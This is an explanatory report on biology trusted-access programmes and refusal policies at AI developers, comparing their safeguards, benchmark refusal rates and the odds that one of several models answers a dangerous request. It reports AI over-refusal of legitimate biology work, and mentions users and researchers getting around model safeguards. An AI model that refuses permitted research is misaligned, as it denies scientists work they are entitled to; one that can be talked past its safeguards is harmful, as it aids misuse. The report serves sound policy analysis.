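# Trusted access programmes and shared refusal policies for biology across AI developers

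## What is a trusted access programme, and what could developers coordinate?

A trusted access programme gives vetted users capabilities or answers that an AI developer withholds from the public. In biology, the users are typically research institutions, and the withheld answers are those that could also help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have such programmes, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). OpenAI offers "certain vetted and trusted customers" a less restricted version of its services, according to its help page for applicants, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. The company acknowledges there that its standard safeguards cause considerable friction for some researchers with beneficial aims.

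Each programme is based on a refusal policy, a set of rules for which requests a model must decline, for whom, and what it may answer instead. Each developer writes its own policy, so a virologist may have to learn several sets of rules and apply to several companies. A person with bad intentions can also try several models and use the most permissive one. To coordinate, developers would agree on some of these rules together.

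### Why the content of a request is not enough

Much of biology is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious activity across Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the same information goes into a bioweapon as into an antidote or a vaccine. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how, during the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers used AI models trained on protein sequences to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments. Vaccine designers need such predictions to keep up with the virus, but an attacker trying to make a virus that escapes immunity could want them too, and would phrase the question in the same way.

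Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who made it and why. A safety system that checks only the text lacks that information, so it makes arbitrary choices, refusing some legitimate requests (over-refusal) and answering some it should have declined (under-refusal). Making the rule stricter or looser reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both at once, a developer has to know something about the person asking.

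How much this matters depends on uplift, which is how much better a person can do a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. The evidence that Chan and colleagues review is mixed. In a randomised study of 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone. On a test of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model answered 43.8% of questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own areas of expertise. None of these results shows that a novice with a chatbot could build a weapon. Troubleshooting is also a large part of what working virologists want from a model, so blocking it for everyone takes away some of the most valuable help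 a developer could offer science.

### One request and four safeguards

Suppose a virologist at a vaccine laboratory asks a model why her cultures keep failing, and a person with no laboratory affiliation and bad motives asks the same question.

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data. A developer leaves out material it considers too easy to misuse, in the hope that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later recovered a modest part of the missing ability by further training, and Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is insufficient. Filtering also withholds the knowledge from legitimate virologists. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the same objection to "unlearning", which removes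 knowledge after training, because a model without any dual-use capabilities could be useless to legitimate researchers.

If the model does know the answer, the next safeguard is trained refusal, which is built into the model itself. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests from the general public, it trains them to give high-level insights but withhold the detail a novice would need. It considers step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting risky. Both of our users would therefore get an overview of why cultures fail, but no diagnosis.

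Users sometimes find wordings that bypass a model's training, so developers add safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block or reroute those in a restricted category. OpenAI runs such monitors on all products that use its most advanced models. When a monitor classifies an answer as unsafe, it blocks the answer and triggers an automated review and, where necessary, a human one. NTI's *Risky Business*, a commentary on the safeguards around OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, describes two steps, in which one system flags conversations about biology and a further analysis determines whether the answer is dangerous.

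Account monitoring comes last and covers behaviour over time. OpenAI can suspend an account, investigate the user further and, in egregious cases, notify the police. This is the first stage at which the company considers the person as well as the text, but it may know little more than an email address and a history of questions. Many questions about viruses in that history could simply mean that the user is a virologist.

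A trusted access programme lets reviewed users make requests that a safeguard would otherwise restrict. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes one way to do this, in which the developer keeps two versions of a model, one with the dual-use capability and one without. When the system detects an attempt to use that capability, it checks whether the user has passed a review. Users who have passed reach the full version through a separate, secured connection, and everyone else gets the restricted version. The virologist now receives her diagnosis, and the other user still receives the overview. Because the check runs only when someone tries to use the dual-use capability, the developer can offer the rest of the model widely without vetting everybody.

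Vetting users cannot restore knowledge that filtering has removed. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of how models handle biology requests, proposes keeping restrictions on the most dangerous regulated pathogens and toxins even for verified researchers. It also lists practical obstacles, including users who share their credentials, applicants who fake them, institutions with uneven oversight, and the difficulty of verifying intent as well as identity. Chan and colleagues add that insiders can bypass verification altogether. Vetting reduces the number of people who could misuse a capability, but a malicious member of a respectable laboratory would still get through.

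### Four forms of coordination

A developer can run all of this alone, but developers could also coordinate it in four ways, each with its own drawbacks for participating companies.

Developers could adopt common categories, so that "restricted" covers the same topics at every company. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives an example. Experts with doctorates wrote 542 test prompts and sorted them into three tiers. The narrowest tier holds the highest-risk topics, which SecureBio thinks models should restrict. The middle tier holds potentially risky topics that verified researchers should be able to reach, and the last holds benign and close-to-boundary biology that should be open to everyone. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes shared categories for an earlier step, deciding which data to filter.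 Its taxonomy covers the biological data most prone to misuse, so that developers no longer make that decision in isolation. A company that adopts outside categories gives up some freedom to set restrictions that suit its customers and its view of the threat. It also has to disclose roughly what it restricts now, and OpenAI already keeps some details of its safeguards secret because they could help people get around them.

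Developers could go further by agreeing on a common minimum, a set of requests that every participant refuses, while each stays free to refuse more. If it works, an attacker gains nothing on those topics by moving from one participant to another. Each developer would lose the right to answer the listed requests and any customers who would have chosen it for being more permissive. It would also have to disclose evidence that its models comply, and keep doing so after release, because SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

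If several developers recognised the same vetting, researchers would not have to repeat the process at every company. One body would check a user's identity, institution, purpose and safety oversight, and others would accept the result. The result could take the form of a credential, which is a signed digital statement of who vetted the user, for what and for how long. A developer that accepted another body's vetting would give up some control over who can use its most sensitive capabilities, and would bear some of the consequences if that body made a mistake. It would also have to disclose its admission criteria and, to some extent, the names of its customers. OpenAI's criteria include an institution's biosafety and security controls.

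The remaining form is shared warnings, in which one developer tells others about a suspicious user or pattern of use. The argument for them is that malicious users do not keep to one product. The Irish Times reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used tools from five developers, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in part to design explosive devices. That case did not involve biology, but in any field, a company that suspends an account cannot stop its owner from opening another with a competitor. To give a useful warning, a developer must disclose information about its own users, reveal something of how it detects misuse, and perhaps admit that its safeguards failed.

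The four forms depend on one another to different degrees. A credential for virology research is of little use to a second developer unless both companies define it the same way, and developers cannot set a common minimum without agreeing on what it covers. Common categories are therefore the natural place to start, though developers could begin sharing warnings without them when a request is indisputably dangerous.

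### From proposals to biology programmes

Checking users predates the biology programmes. Banks have long used "know-your-customer" checks to establish who clients are before they open an account. *Structured access* (2022) applied similar reasoning to AI, distinguishing controls built into the software from "procedural use controls", which govern how people get access. In its example, a developer that did not want its model used for medical diagnosis could vet users and turn away anyone who wanted to use it that way, instead of removing medical text from the training data. Early practice was cruder, with some developers placing a model behind an online interface and admitting only a small group. As *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out, this also shut people out of the model's harmless capabilities.

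That Google DeepMind paper appeared in April 2025 and called access control "still an emerging area" in AI. In May Wybitul set out a framework in which only verified users could obtain dual-use answers, and described it as a high-level proposal. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Anthropic activated new precautions when it released Claude 4 that month, because the model might aid biological and nuclear threats. In June OpenAI announced that it expected its upcoming models to be able to give meaningful help to novices with basic training who wanted to create a biological or chemical threat. In the same post it promised vetted institutions access to "maximally helpful models", and it later launched its special access programme for life science research.

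In 2026 the programmes became more specialised. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, in April and then opened it to selected developers and government partners who work on defences against disease (The Decoder, *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model to help governments*).

### What exists between companies

A single company runs each of these programmes. As of early December 2026, no developers have announced a joint refusal policy for biology or a vetting decision that more than one of them accepts.

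An arrangement in Britain shows that developers can choose the same trusted user without combining their access programmes. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), published in October, announced a non-profit laboratory to which OpenAI and Anthropic will each give trusted access to their models, while Google DeepMind "will look to" do the same. The announcement lists the companies' commitments separately, with OpenAI providing access through its own Rosalind programme, and describes no common procedure for deciding which laboratory staff may make which requests.

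Common categories, such as SecureBio's tiers, exist only as research proposals. Chan and colleagues find that developers and policymakers have not set clear, consistently applied boundaries around the riskiest capabilities. A common minimum is also only a proposal. Developers' policies overlap on extreme uses such as terrorism, which they prohibit, but each company can change its own rules without asking the others.

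Of the measures developers could coordinate, shared warnings come closest to having an existing channel. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to share safety information. No public announcement shows that members have used this agreement to warn one another about individual biology users.

Several broader initiatives could adopt such rules. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according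 to people familiar with the plan cited in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (The Information), but no launch has been reported so far. A Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), lists the body's intended work: supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting safety incidents, following up on the companies' voluntary commitments, and accrediting auditors. The list does not include biology refusals or user vetting, although the testing and auditing could later support both.

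Two public pledges have more members but are less specific. Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September, agreeing to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. In November, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined six governments in a "Paris call" that commits them to common technical standards and early warnings about emerging threats. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and it was not yet clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

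## What do the developers' own biology programmes allow today?

Developers differ in how they give approved users fuller biology answers. OpenAI runs several access routes, which differ in who can apply and which models they cover. Anthropic offers one underlying model in two versions, a restricted one for the public and a less restricted one for vetted organisations. Google DeepMind has disclosed much less about its arrangements.

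### OpenAI's four routes

The Life Science Research Special Access Program is for select institutions that already have a service agreement with OpenAI. They apply through their account representative, so a laboratory without one has no obvious way to apply. Approved institutions get more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block answers associated with weaponisation or "other acute risks". OpenAI's ordinary usage policies still apply, and the company continues to monitor for abuse.

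OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets vetted organisations use the company's "mainline" models for legitimate work in biology and the life sciences, according to its public application form, *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The person who fills in the form applies on behalf of an organisation and must have the authority to commit it. OpenAI wants to verify that person's identity and affiliation, and it expects the research to fit the institution's mission. A marketing firm that wants to study viral proteins would therefore have more to explain than a vaccine institute. OpenAI can ask for further documents before approval and at any time afterwards.

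OpenAI may approve a broad range of uses, including vaccine and drug development, genomics, public health, biosafety and regulatory work, as well as scientific education under an institution's supervision. However, a customer may only carry out the activities described in its approved application, and it must tell OpenAI about material changes to the information in it. A laboratory that gained access for diagnostics and then moved into vaccine design would probably have to report the change before using the programme for the new work.

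Most of the contract concerns how the institution controls its own staff. On the form, the institution describes its policies on misconduct, its channels for reporting it, and controls such as periodic reviews of who has access. It also names a person who handles insider threats and oversees how staff use the programme. If the institution suspects unauthorised access or misuse, it must notify OpenAI within 24 hours, even if the suspicion is unconfirmed.

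Vetting does not stop malicious insiders, and OpenAI cannot watch a laboratory's staff, so it makes the laboratory responsible for monitoring them. OpenAI runs its own insider-risk programme to help secure its models' parameters, and its customers must do similar work on a smaller scale. The arrangement depends heavily on what institutions say about themselves. Giving false information is a material breach of contract, which gives applicants a reason to be honest, but OpenAI can act on a breach only if someone discovers it.

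The contract also puts much of the legal risk on the customer. OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If someone uses the customer's access credentials in violation of the terms and a third party makes a claim as a result, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, including reasonable legal fees. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this. OpenAI can change the terms by posting a new version online, and a customer accepts the new terms by continuing to use the programme. Unlike a large university, a small laboratory may have no lawyers to assess these terms and might have to sign without knowing how much it could owe.

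OpenAI directs organisations that need its "most bio-capable models" to a separate application for GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, rather than to either of these routes. Biodefence developers and government partners can get access to that model through Rosalind Biodefense. It is unclear how the Special Access Program relates to the online form, or whether approval for one route counts towards an application for another. If it does not, an institution that applies for more than one route could face repeated vetting by the same company.

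### Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 for restricted use. Both have the same underlying architecture, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards relaxed for particular kinds of research, according to HLTH (2026). At launch, only selected biology researchers and participants in Project Glasswing, which gives cyber defenders early access, could use Mythos 5.

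Anthropic was able to release Fable 5 to the public sooner by blocking almost all biology on it. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), its assessments showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic estimated that waiting for more precise safeguards would delay the release by weeks or months. It chose instead to release the model with a very broad safety classifier and refine the classifier afterwards, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate biologists in the meantime.

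When the classifier detects a restricted biology request, the system sends it to a weaker model from Anthropic's Opus family. Anthropic calls this a "fallback". The user usually still gets an answer, but from a model that is less able to help an attacker. The virologist with failing cultures would get whatever help Opus can offer, while her colleague in physics would continue to use Fable.

The quality of that help changes as Anthropic replaces the fallback model. HLTH reported in June that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8, and by August it was falling back to Opus 5. A user whose question was blocked both times could thus receive a better answer in August than in June. The design remains safe only if each new Opus model stays below the level of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Fable.

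Rerouting also complicates scientific record-keeping. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) advises researchers to record the exact model, the time and any fallback for each piece of work. Without this record, a laboratory could attribute a result to Fable when Opus produced part of it, and another laboratory would have trouble repeating the analysis.

Anthropic defends the block on dual-use work with examples from medicine in which beneficial and dangerous research overlap. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research on components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. The company argues that sophisticated attackers can exploit such overlaps, and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

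A state weapons programme might also pass vetting, because it could supply a convincing institution and research purpose more easily than a lone attacker. Vetting is likely to work best against individuals and small groups, who would struggle to fake a laboratory.

### The August classifier rewrite

Fable 5's launch "was swiftly greeted with a backlash from AI researchers" once it emerged that the system's broad classifier would reroute questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*.

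Anthropic responded on 7 August with a new version of its classifier. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the rules for which content it allows and restricts, to describe benign uses in more detail. They also asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data based on the rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests.

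Anthropic's illustration places all biology requests on a line from clearly benign to clearly harmful. Dual-use requests sit just before the harmful ones. The classifier blocks these and also a safety margin of requests just before them, which are very likely benign, in case it has misjudged them. At launch, this margin was very wide and included many ordinary health questions. The August version narrowed the margin but still blocked dual-use requests.

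In its own tests, Anthropic found that the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products. The update mostly benefits people who want to understand a symptom, interpret laboratory results or learn biology, and healthcare professionals with clinical questions.

The figure is a poor measure of researchers' access. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, noted that Anthropic still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic also restricts molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A virologist who asked 20 questions about her work could have had all 20 rerouted both before and after the update.

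The 85% also measures only how much less often the classifier interrupts conversations, not how many dangerous requests it now misses. Anthropic says the classifier still "generally" catches such requests but gives no number. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement came from a better classifier and how much, if any, from accepting more risk.

### The Life Sciences Verification Program and the US government

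Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professional biologists access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are more permissive for biology. Since the program loosens the safeguards on Opus and Sonnet too, those models evidently restrict some biology for ordinary users. A researcher whose question falls back from Fable to Opus could therefore meet a further restriction there.

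On 27 August, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the programme's first participants and that other researchers in biology and chemistry would have to keep using Opus-class models. In early September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as invite-only. By November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, researchers could apply to join, and the programme covered a newer model.

Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, so a vetted biologist who moves to Mythos mainly gets lighter safeguards. Approval for OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, by contrast, gives access to a specialised model that the public does not have.

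Participants give up some confidentiality in return. By default, Anthropic retains data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor for misuse. A drug company might object, since its questions could reveal compounds it has not yet patented. To address this, Anthropic planned to phase in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from the autumn, which would run automated monitoring on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible customers of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme who already have an agreement that Anthropic retains none of their data can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic mentions no such exception for life scientists.

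The US government has controlled whether Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 at all. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the restrictions came after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations after the government gave its approval on 26 June, and continued to work with officials on extending access to more partners in the US and abroad. Selected biologists used the same model, so a dispute about cybersecurity could disrupt their access too.

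The government then had a part in the biology programme itself. In August Anthropic said it was working "in partnership with the US government" to establish access for life sciences professionals. When it launched Fable 5.1 in September, it again said it had developed the biology programme in partnership with the government. It is unclear from these brief descriptions whether officials help choose participants, review the safeguards, or only advised on the design. This matters for coordination because, if officials vet the participants, other American developers might accept the result, but a laboratory in another country may hesitate to let a foreign government decide which research tools it can use.

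### How the programmes compare

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published terms that can be compared with these. Its April 2025 safety paper describes reviewed access only broadly, without specifying where researchers would apply or what they would have to sign. GPT-Rosalind has a separate application from the two OpenAI programmes below.

| | OpenAI: Special Access Program | OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program |
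|---|---|---|---|
| **Who may apply** | Select institutions that have a service agreement | Organisations, through a person with authority to apply | Life sciences researchers; Mythos is for vetted organisations |
| **What the company checks** | Governance, biosafety, security and intended use | Identity, affiliation, authority, and whether the research fits the institution's mission | The organisation, before it gets access |
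| **What approval unlocks** | More detailed answers in dual-use areas | Mainline models for approved biology work | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with more permissive biology safeguards |
| **What remains off limits** | Weaponisation and other acute risks | Uses outside the approved application | Whatever the remaining safeguards restrict |
| **Monitoring** | OpenAI monitors for abuse | The institution oversees its users and reports problems within 24 hours | Anthropic retains Mythos data for 30 days by default |
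| **Main terms** | Service agreement and usage policies | Indemnity, suspension without refund, duty to report changes | Monitoring on the customer's own infrastructure once available |

The companies share a general approach of approving institutions more readily than individuals, keeping some safeguards in place after approval, and continuing to watch for misuse. They differ most in what they unlock. OpenAI promises fuller answers in dual-use areas under its Special Access Program, and its online form defines access by a list of research activities. Anthropic defines access by model and by how strict the safeguards are. Another company therefore could not tell from a virologist's "approved" status which of her questions to answer.

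The programmes also make different parties responsible for monitoring. OpenAI's online form requires the institution to monitor its own staff, while Anthropic keeps the data it needs to monitor users itself. Each method can miss warning signs that the other would catch. A laboratory may notice that a colleague is behaving strangely but never read his prompts, while a developer can read the prompts without knowing that he has just been dismissed.

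### Researchers outside large institutions

Individual users also complained about Fable 5's original safeguards. *Five Things* (2026), a newsletter on biodefence, called them "super-sensitive" and gave examples of blocked requests from its author and another user, Stephen D. Turner. These are anecdotes from before the August rewrite, but they show that the broad classifier affected people who follow biodefence closely, some of whom could be expected to support strict safeguards in principle.

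The August update helped such users with everyday questions. Someone who does dual-use research outside a large institution has a harder problem, because the access programmes assume an organisation with staff and procedures. An independent virologist has no institutional mission for OpenAI to compare with her project. A three-person company can hardly separate duties between privileged roles or appoint someone to watch for insider threats. Community laboratories, where members of the public share equipment, might struggle to vouch for everyone who comes in.

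The developers set these requirements because an institution can supervise and discipline a researcher, and can lose its own access if it ignores a problem. A developer has no comparable leverage over an individual applicant. But the requirements measure how well an organisation can document its controls as much as how safe its research is. A careful scientist in a small laboratory may be unable to apply, even though she may present less risk than a careless scientist at a famous university who can.

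Applying has become easier in some respects. Organisations without an existing contract can use OpenAI's online form and accept the standard services agreement, and applicants without an OpenAI organisation ID can select "N/A". A small biotechnology company can therefore apply without knowing anyone at OpenAI, though it still has to meet the other conditions.

Anthropic has done more to reduce costs for researchers. In August it offered scientists 10,000 places on a free or discounted plan. Applicants must be principal investigators (heads of research groups) or hold an equivalent position at an academic or non-profit institution. Once verified, they can add other members of their laboratory. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project through the company's AI for Science programme. Anthropic says any researcher may apply, but it lists "attached to a research institution"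 among the team credentials it considers when evaluating applications.

AI for Science makes access cheaper but does not change which questions a model will answer. It screens projects for biosecurity risks, as a trusted access programme would, but does not give successful applicants access to non-public models. A researcher whose project passed that review and received $50,000 in credits could still find that Fable reroutes their virology questions. They would need to apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program, where Mythos 5.2 costs at least $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens.

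### Several companies and one laboratory in Britain

When the Cabinet Office announced Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it trusted access, and Google DeepMind made a more tentative promise. The lab could become the first place where scientists routinely compare what each company allows trusted users to do.

The laboratory's access is parallel: each company makes its own arrangement with it. If a scientist there asks an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model the same question about a virus, OpenAI applies the rules of its Rosalind programme and Anthropic applies its own. One model may answer while the other declines, and neither company would be breaking a promise, because they never agreed on what the laboratory's staff should be able to ask.

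Under terms like those of Trusted Access for Biology Research, the laboratory would have to tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspected that someone had stolen a login. The terms would not require it to tell Anthropic, even if the thief had taken logins for both services. OpenAI could therefore suspend the laboratory's access while Anthropic continued to serve it.

The choice of laboratory also provides little evidence of how the companies would treat less prominent applicants. A non-profit institution supported by a national government is about as easy to trust as any user could be. Two companies can independently reach the same decision about it and still disagree about a university in a country they know less well, or a new company with six employees. To share a policy, they would have to agree in advance on the criteria for those harder cases, on what approved users may request, and on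 what each company must do when another withdraws its approval.

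## How much do models' refusals differ, and does it matter?

In a test of dangerous biology requests, one model may refuse almost all of them while another answers almost all of them. A shared minimum standard for refusals would narrow that gap. Whether that is worth doing depends on how many of the same requests the models refuse, since an attacker needs only one model to answer, and on how much the answer would help the attacker.

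### BioTIER's results for 52 models

*BioTIER* compares more models than any other test of biology refusals described here. Fifteen specialists wrote its 542 prompts by hand. Each prompt went through three rounds of expert review and entered the test only if the reviewers agreed on it. The team then checked for gaps in coverage and wrote more prompts to fill them.

Of these prompts, 249 cover the highest-risk topics, 149 cover dual-use research meant for verified researchers, and 144 cover harmless biology meant for everyone. The study's researchers would allow answers on the highest-risk topics only for a few specially vetted biosecurity testers. The prompts vary in tone, length and apparent expertise, so a model cannot score well just by refusing anything that sounds dangerous.

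The researchers tested 52 models from ten developers between April and June 2026 and gave each model every prompt ten times. If a developer's safety filter blocked the request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three small AI models voted on whether the response contained what the user had asked for. Partial answers and answers with warnings counted as answers. Because the test treats every user as a member of the public, a perfect model would refuse all 398 prompts in the two restricted sets.

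| Model | Restricted prompts refused, first run | Restricted prompts refused, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 73.4% | not rerun |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | not rerun |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.1% | not rerun |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.1% | not rerun |
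| Mistral's three models | 9.1% to 10.2% | not rerun |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | not rerun |

Anthropic's most capable models refused the most, but a model's developer is a poor predictor of how often it refuses. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than a third as many restricted prompts as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer generations also tend to refuse more. OpenAI's GPT-4 series refused roughly 11% to 26% of restricted prompts, and its GPT-5 series 47% to 73%.

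Scores on the harmless prompts were much closer together, with most models answering more than 98%. The main exceptions were Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%). Most of the harmless prompts they refused, such as questions about biosafety rules or how pathogens evolve, were close to a dangerous topic. The strictest models therefore refuse harmless questions most often in the areas where virologists work.

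A model can become stricter without refusing many more harmless prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on restricted prompts rose by 28 percentage points from May to July, while its score on harmless prompts barely changed. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* attributes the rise to new filters that Google placed around the model. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. Because refusal rates can change within weeks, a comparison of developers is accurate only for the date of the test.

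BioTIER measures which prompts a model answers, not whether the answers are correct or would help an attacker. A weak model that gives wrong instructions fails the test just as badly as a strong model that gives correct ones. The researchers used single questions in English, without long conversations or attempts to get around the safeguards, so a high score does not show that a model would withstand a determined user. They also tested the models only with ordinary public access, so the results do not show whether models answer the 149 prompts meant for verified researchers under OpenAI's or Anthropic's trusted access programmes. Developers would have to settle that question to adopt a shared set of user tiers.

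### BioSecBench-Refusal and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on harmless requests that look dangerous and dangerous requests that look harmless. Agents are models that can open files and use software to complete a task. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks. The 61 routine tasks come from published research but contain alarming words. In one, the agent must design molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as a developer of antivenom might. The 46 red-team tasks are fictional and hide a hazard in the attached data. One asks for help producing an unnamed protein, and the agent can discover that the protein is toxic only by inspecting the file.

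The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, with three attempts at each task. In the "direct" framing, they simply asked the agent to do the work. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on red-team tasks, which contained a hidden hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the red-team tasks.

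Most refusals came from the provider's filters before the model had processed the task. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks given to GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined only another 4%. Combinations that refused many routine tasks also refused many red-team tasks (correlation 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the safeguards react more to the wording of a request than to the biology behind it.

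In the "meta" framing, the agent was told that the task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked to accept or refuse it, giving a reason. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of red-team tasks this way, compared with 13% in the direct framing. The gain is small and uncertain, because the filters blocked so many requests that few reached the model. But in one combination, GPT-5.5 itself also refused 20% of the routine tasks after being told to look for risks.

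Wintermute and colleagues chose the routine tasks to measure strictness, not to list requests that a model should always answer, and they say that no single refusal profile is correct. Still, a 74% refusal rate shows that a model is stricter than the journals that published the original research. The red-team result partly reflects how the tasks were written, since a filter that reads only the prompt will usually miss a hazard placed in an attachment. Many of the authors work for the biotechnology firms American Wetware and LatchBio, which gives them a stake in the subject. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, co-author Patrick Boyle describes his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration".

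Models sometimes refuse a harmful task even when its purpose is concealed. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents perform biological tasks, included one such task, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it on every attempt. The same models rarely or never refused a task that involved programming a laboratory robot. A developer's average refusal rate can therefore hide large differences between topics.

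### Why a refusal rate is not enough

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on dangerous requests but be useless to biologists. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish general caution from judgement about risk. It uses 47 sets of three protein-design requests. Within each set, the task stays the same and only the target protein changes, from a harmless human protein to one from a more dangerous organism or a toxin. If a model refuses one request in a set and answers another, the difference in risk is the most likely reason.

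Nineteen models given identical prompts refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. The researchers also scored how well each model distinguished dual-use requests from benign ones, on a scale where a perfect model gets 1 and one that refuses everything gets 0. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh in refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It was no better at catching dual-use requests, and its extra refusals were of lower-risk requests.

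Half of the 18 frontier models also gave hedged but helpful answers to dual-use requests. A test that records only "refused" or "answered" misses this middle course, which is close to OpenAI's policy for dual-use requests from the public.

The dual-use requests in this test include work that a public health laboratory might want, such as designing a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin. A high score means a model separates the categories as Weidener and colleagues defined them, but a developer could reasonably define them differently.

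### The chance that at least one model answers

Suppose a user puts the same dangerous request to several models. If each model's decision is independent of the others, the chance that at least one answers is:

**P = 1 − (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)**

Here r₁ is the first model's refusal rate, r₂ the second's, and so on for all n models. Multiplying the rates gives the chance that every model refuses, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one does not.

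A user might send the same dangerous request to four models, three of which refuse 99% of such requests while the fourth refuses 60%. The chance that all four refuse is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.60, or about 58%, so the user gets an answer about 42% of the time. If the weakest model refuses 95% of such requests, the chance of an answer falls to about 8%. If the three strict models refuse 99.9% instead, it falls only to about 40%.

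Developers have similar ideas about what is dangerous, so a model is more likely to refuse a request that another model has refused. In the extreme case, the stricter models refuse everything that the most permissive one refuses, and more. Trying the stricter models then doesn't improve the user's chance of getting an answer, which depends only on the most permissive model.

| Refusal rates of four models | Chance of an answer if refusals are independent | Chance of an answer if refusals overlap completely |
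|---|---|---|
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 60% | 42% | 40% |
| 99%, 99%, 99%, 95% | 8% | 5% |
| 99.9%, 99.9%, 99.9%, 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 34% | 10% |

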